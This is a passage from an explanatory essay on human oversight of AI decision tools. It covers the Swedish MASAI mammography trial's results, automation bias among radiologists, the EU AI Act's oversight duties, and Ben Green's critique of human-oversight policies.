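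Some evidence points the other way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on Okumura and colleagues' study of a similar program, describes their results as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from such help over time. Skill loss therefore seems a real possibility that deserves a randomized trial, but the Polish figures are too uncertain to estimate its size.

### A trial in which oversight worked

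The best evidence for combining a learned system with professionals comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening.

In the study described in AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

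Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that screening found 29% more cancers. The drop in workload is about what the design would produce. If a tenth of the mammograms scored 10 and were read twice, and the rest were read once, the radiologists would do 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer.

A programme could save that work and still be worse if radiologists missed more of the dangerous cancers. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final figures.

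| Outcome | With AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than about 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, which led to headlines about a 12% cut. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a large reduction or a modest increase. The researchers aimed to show that AI support was at most 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard, but they did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

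The improvement in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but it needs some interpretation. If screening finds *D* cancers and *I* more appear in the interval, sensitivity *s* is *D*/(*D* + *I*), and so

$$D=\frac{s}{1-s}\,I$$

The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, so screening must have found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without. Screening with AI support therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. Many of the remaining 65 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have harmed the woman. Only longer follow-up can show how many cancers are of each kind.

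This is a good result even when interpreted cautiously. The radiologists did little more than half as much reading, their rate of false alarms was no higher, and they did not clearly miss more cancers. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the researchers think the result could justify using AI in screening programmes, particularly where radiologists are scarce.

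The division of work probably explains much of MASAI's success. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the system offered an answer and a person had to decide whether to believe it. MASAI mainly used the system's score to decide which mammograms would get a second reading. If a score was wrongly low, one radiologist still read the mammogram. Second readings are also least likely to find a cancer in low-risk mammograms, so the programme lost little by dropping them there.

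At least one radiologist read every mammogram, which avoids the danger described at the end of the previous section, where the people who could have caught a system's worst errors never saw them because the system was confident. Screening may also be an unusually stable setting. The same programme invites women of similar ages every year and takes standard images, while the hospitals that used the Epic sepsis model differed in their patients and in how early sepsis began.

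Like Taib's readers, the radiologists in MASAI had a program's help in spotting suspicious areas, so automation bias could still have led them to miss cancers that the program failed to detect. The interval cancer result suggests that any such misses were limited, or that other gains made up for them.

MASAI shows that radiologists with AI support can match or beat two radiologists without it. The trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't show which feature mattered most. No group had its mammograms read by the program alone, so the trial also can't show whether radiologists with AI support do better than the program.

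### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that it classes as high-risk. They include many that assess people's creditworthiness or their right to public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

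- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Article calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

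Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. The Act's original list of such products includes medical devices.

The experiments above cast doubt on how much some of these abilities help. Dratsch's radiologists and the consultants were free to reject any suggestion, and the physicians had taken a course on AI, but this was not enough. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists Dratsch's suggestions, which include showing the system's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. However, Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no significant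 benefit from showing confidence.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies themselves do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty or controversial algorithm easier to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the person who was supposed to be checking it.

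This could happen with bail decisions. In the American city described in the previous section, most judges who had the final say over a risk score made decisions worse. A court might still answer critics of a score by pointing out that the judge always has the final say. If the score is biased or inaccurate, the court is offering them a safeguard that doesn't work, and the judge takes the blame for the score's mistakes.

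Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan.

A natural reply is that most tests have used poor designs. A person who is asked to accept or reject a finished answer, often without feedback, has a hard time catching errors. In MASAI, the system and the radiologists had different jobs, and this arrangement worked. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, who had their own sources of information, corrected many faulty scores. On this view, the evidence supports improving oversight, and abandoning it would sacrifice real benefits.

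This reply refutes the claim that people can never oversee such systems well. It is a much weaker objection to Green's proposal, because MASAI is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. His point about legitimacy also still holds, since an agency can satisfy critics as easily with a badly designed check as with a good one, and at lower cost.

Article 14 falls between the two positions. It requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which a regulator could read as a demand for proof that the oversight works. But it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many they catch.

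Measuring how well professionals oversee these systems would be hard in many settings. The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up, and a benefits office may never learn which of its refusals were wrong. An easier test is to mix cases with known answers into the ordinary workload, including some the system gets wrong, and count how many of its errors each person catches. Taib and colleagues needed only ten readers and 60 mammograms to find a weakness that long experience had not prevented.
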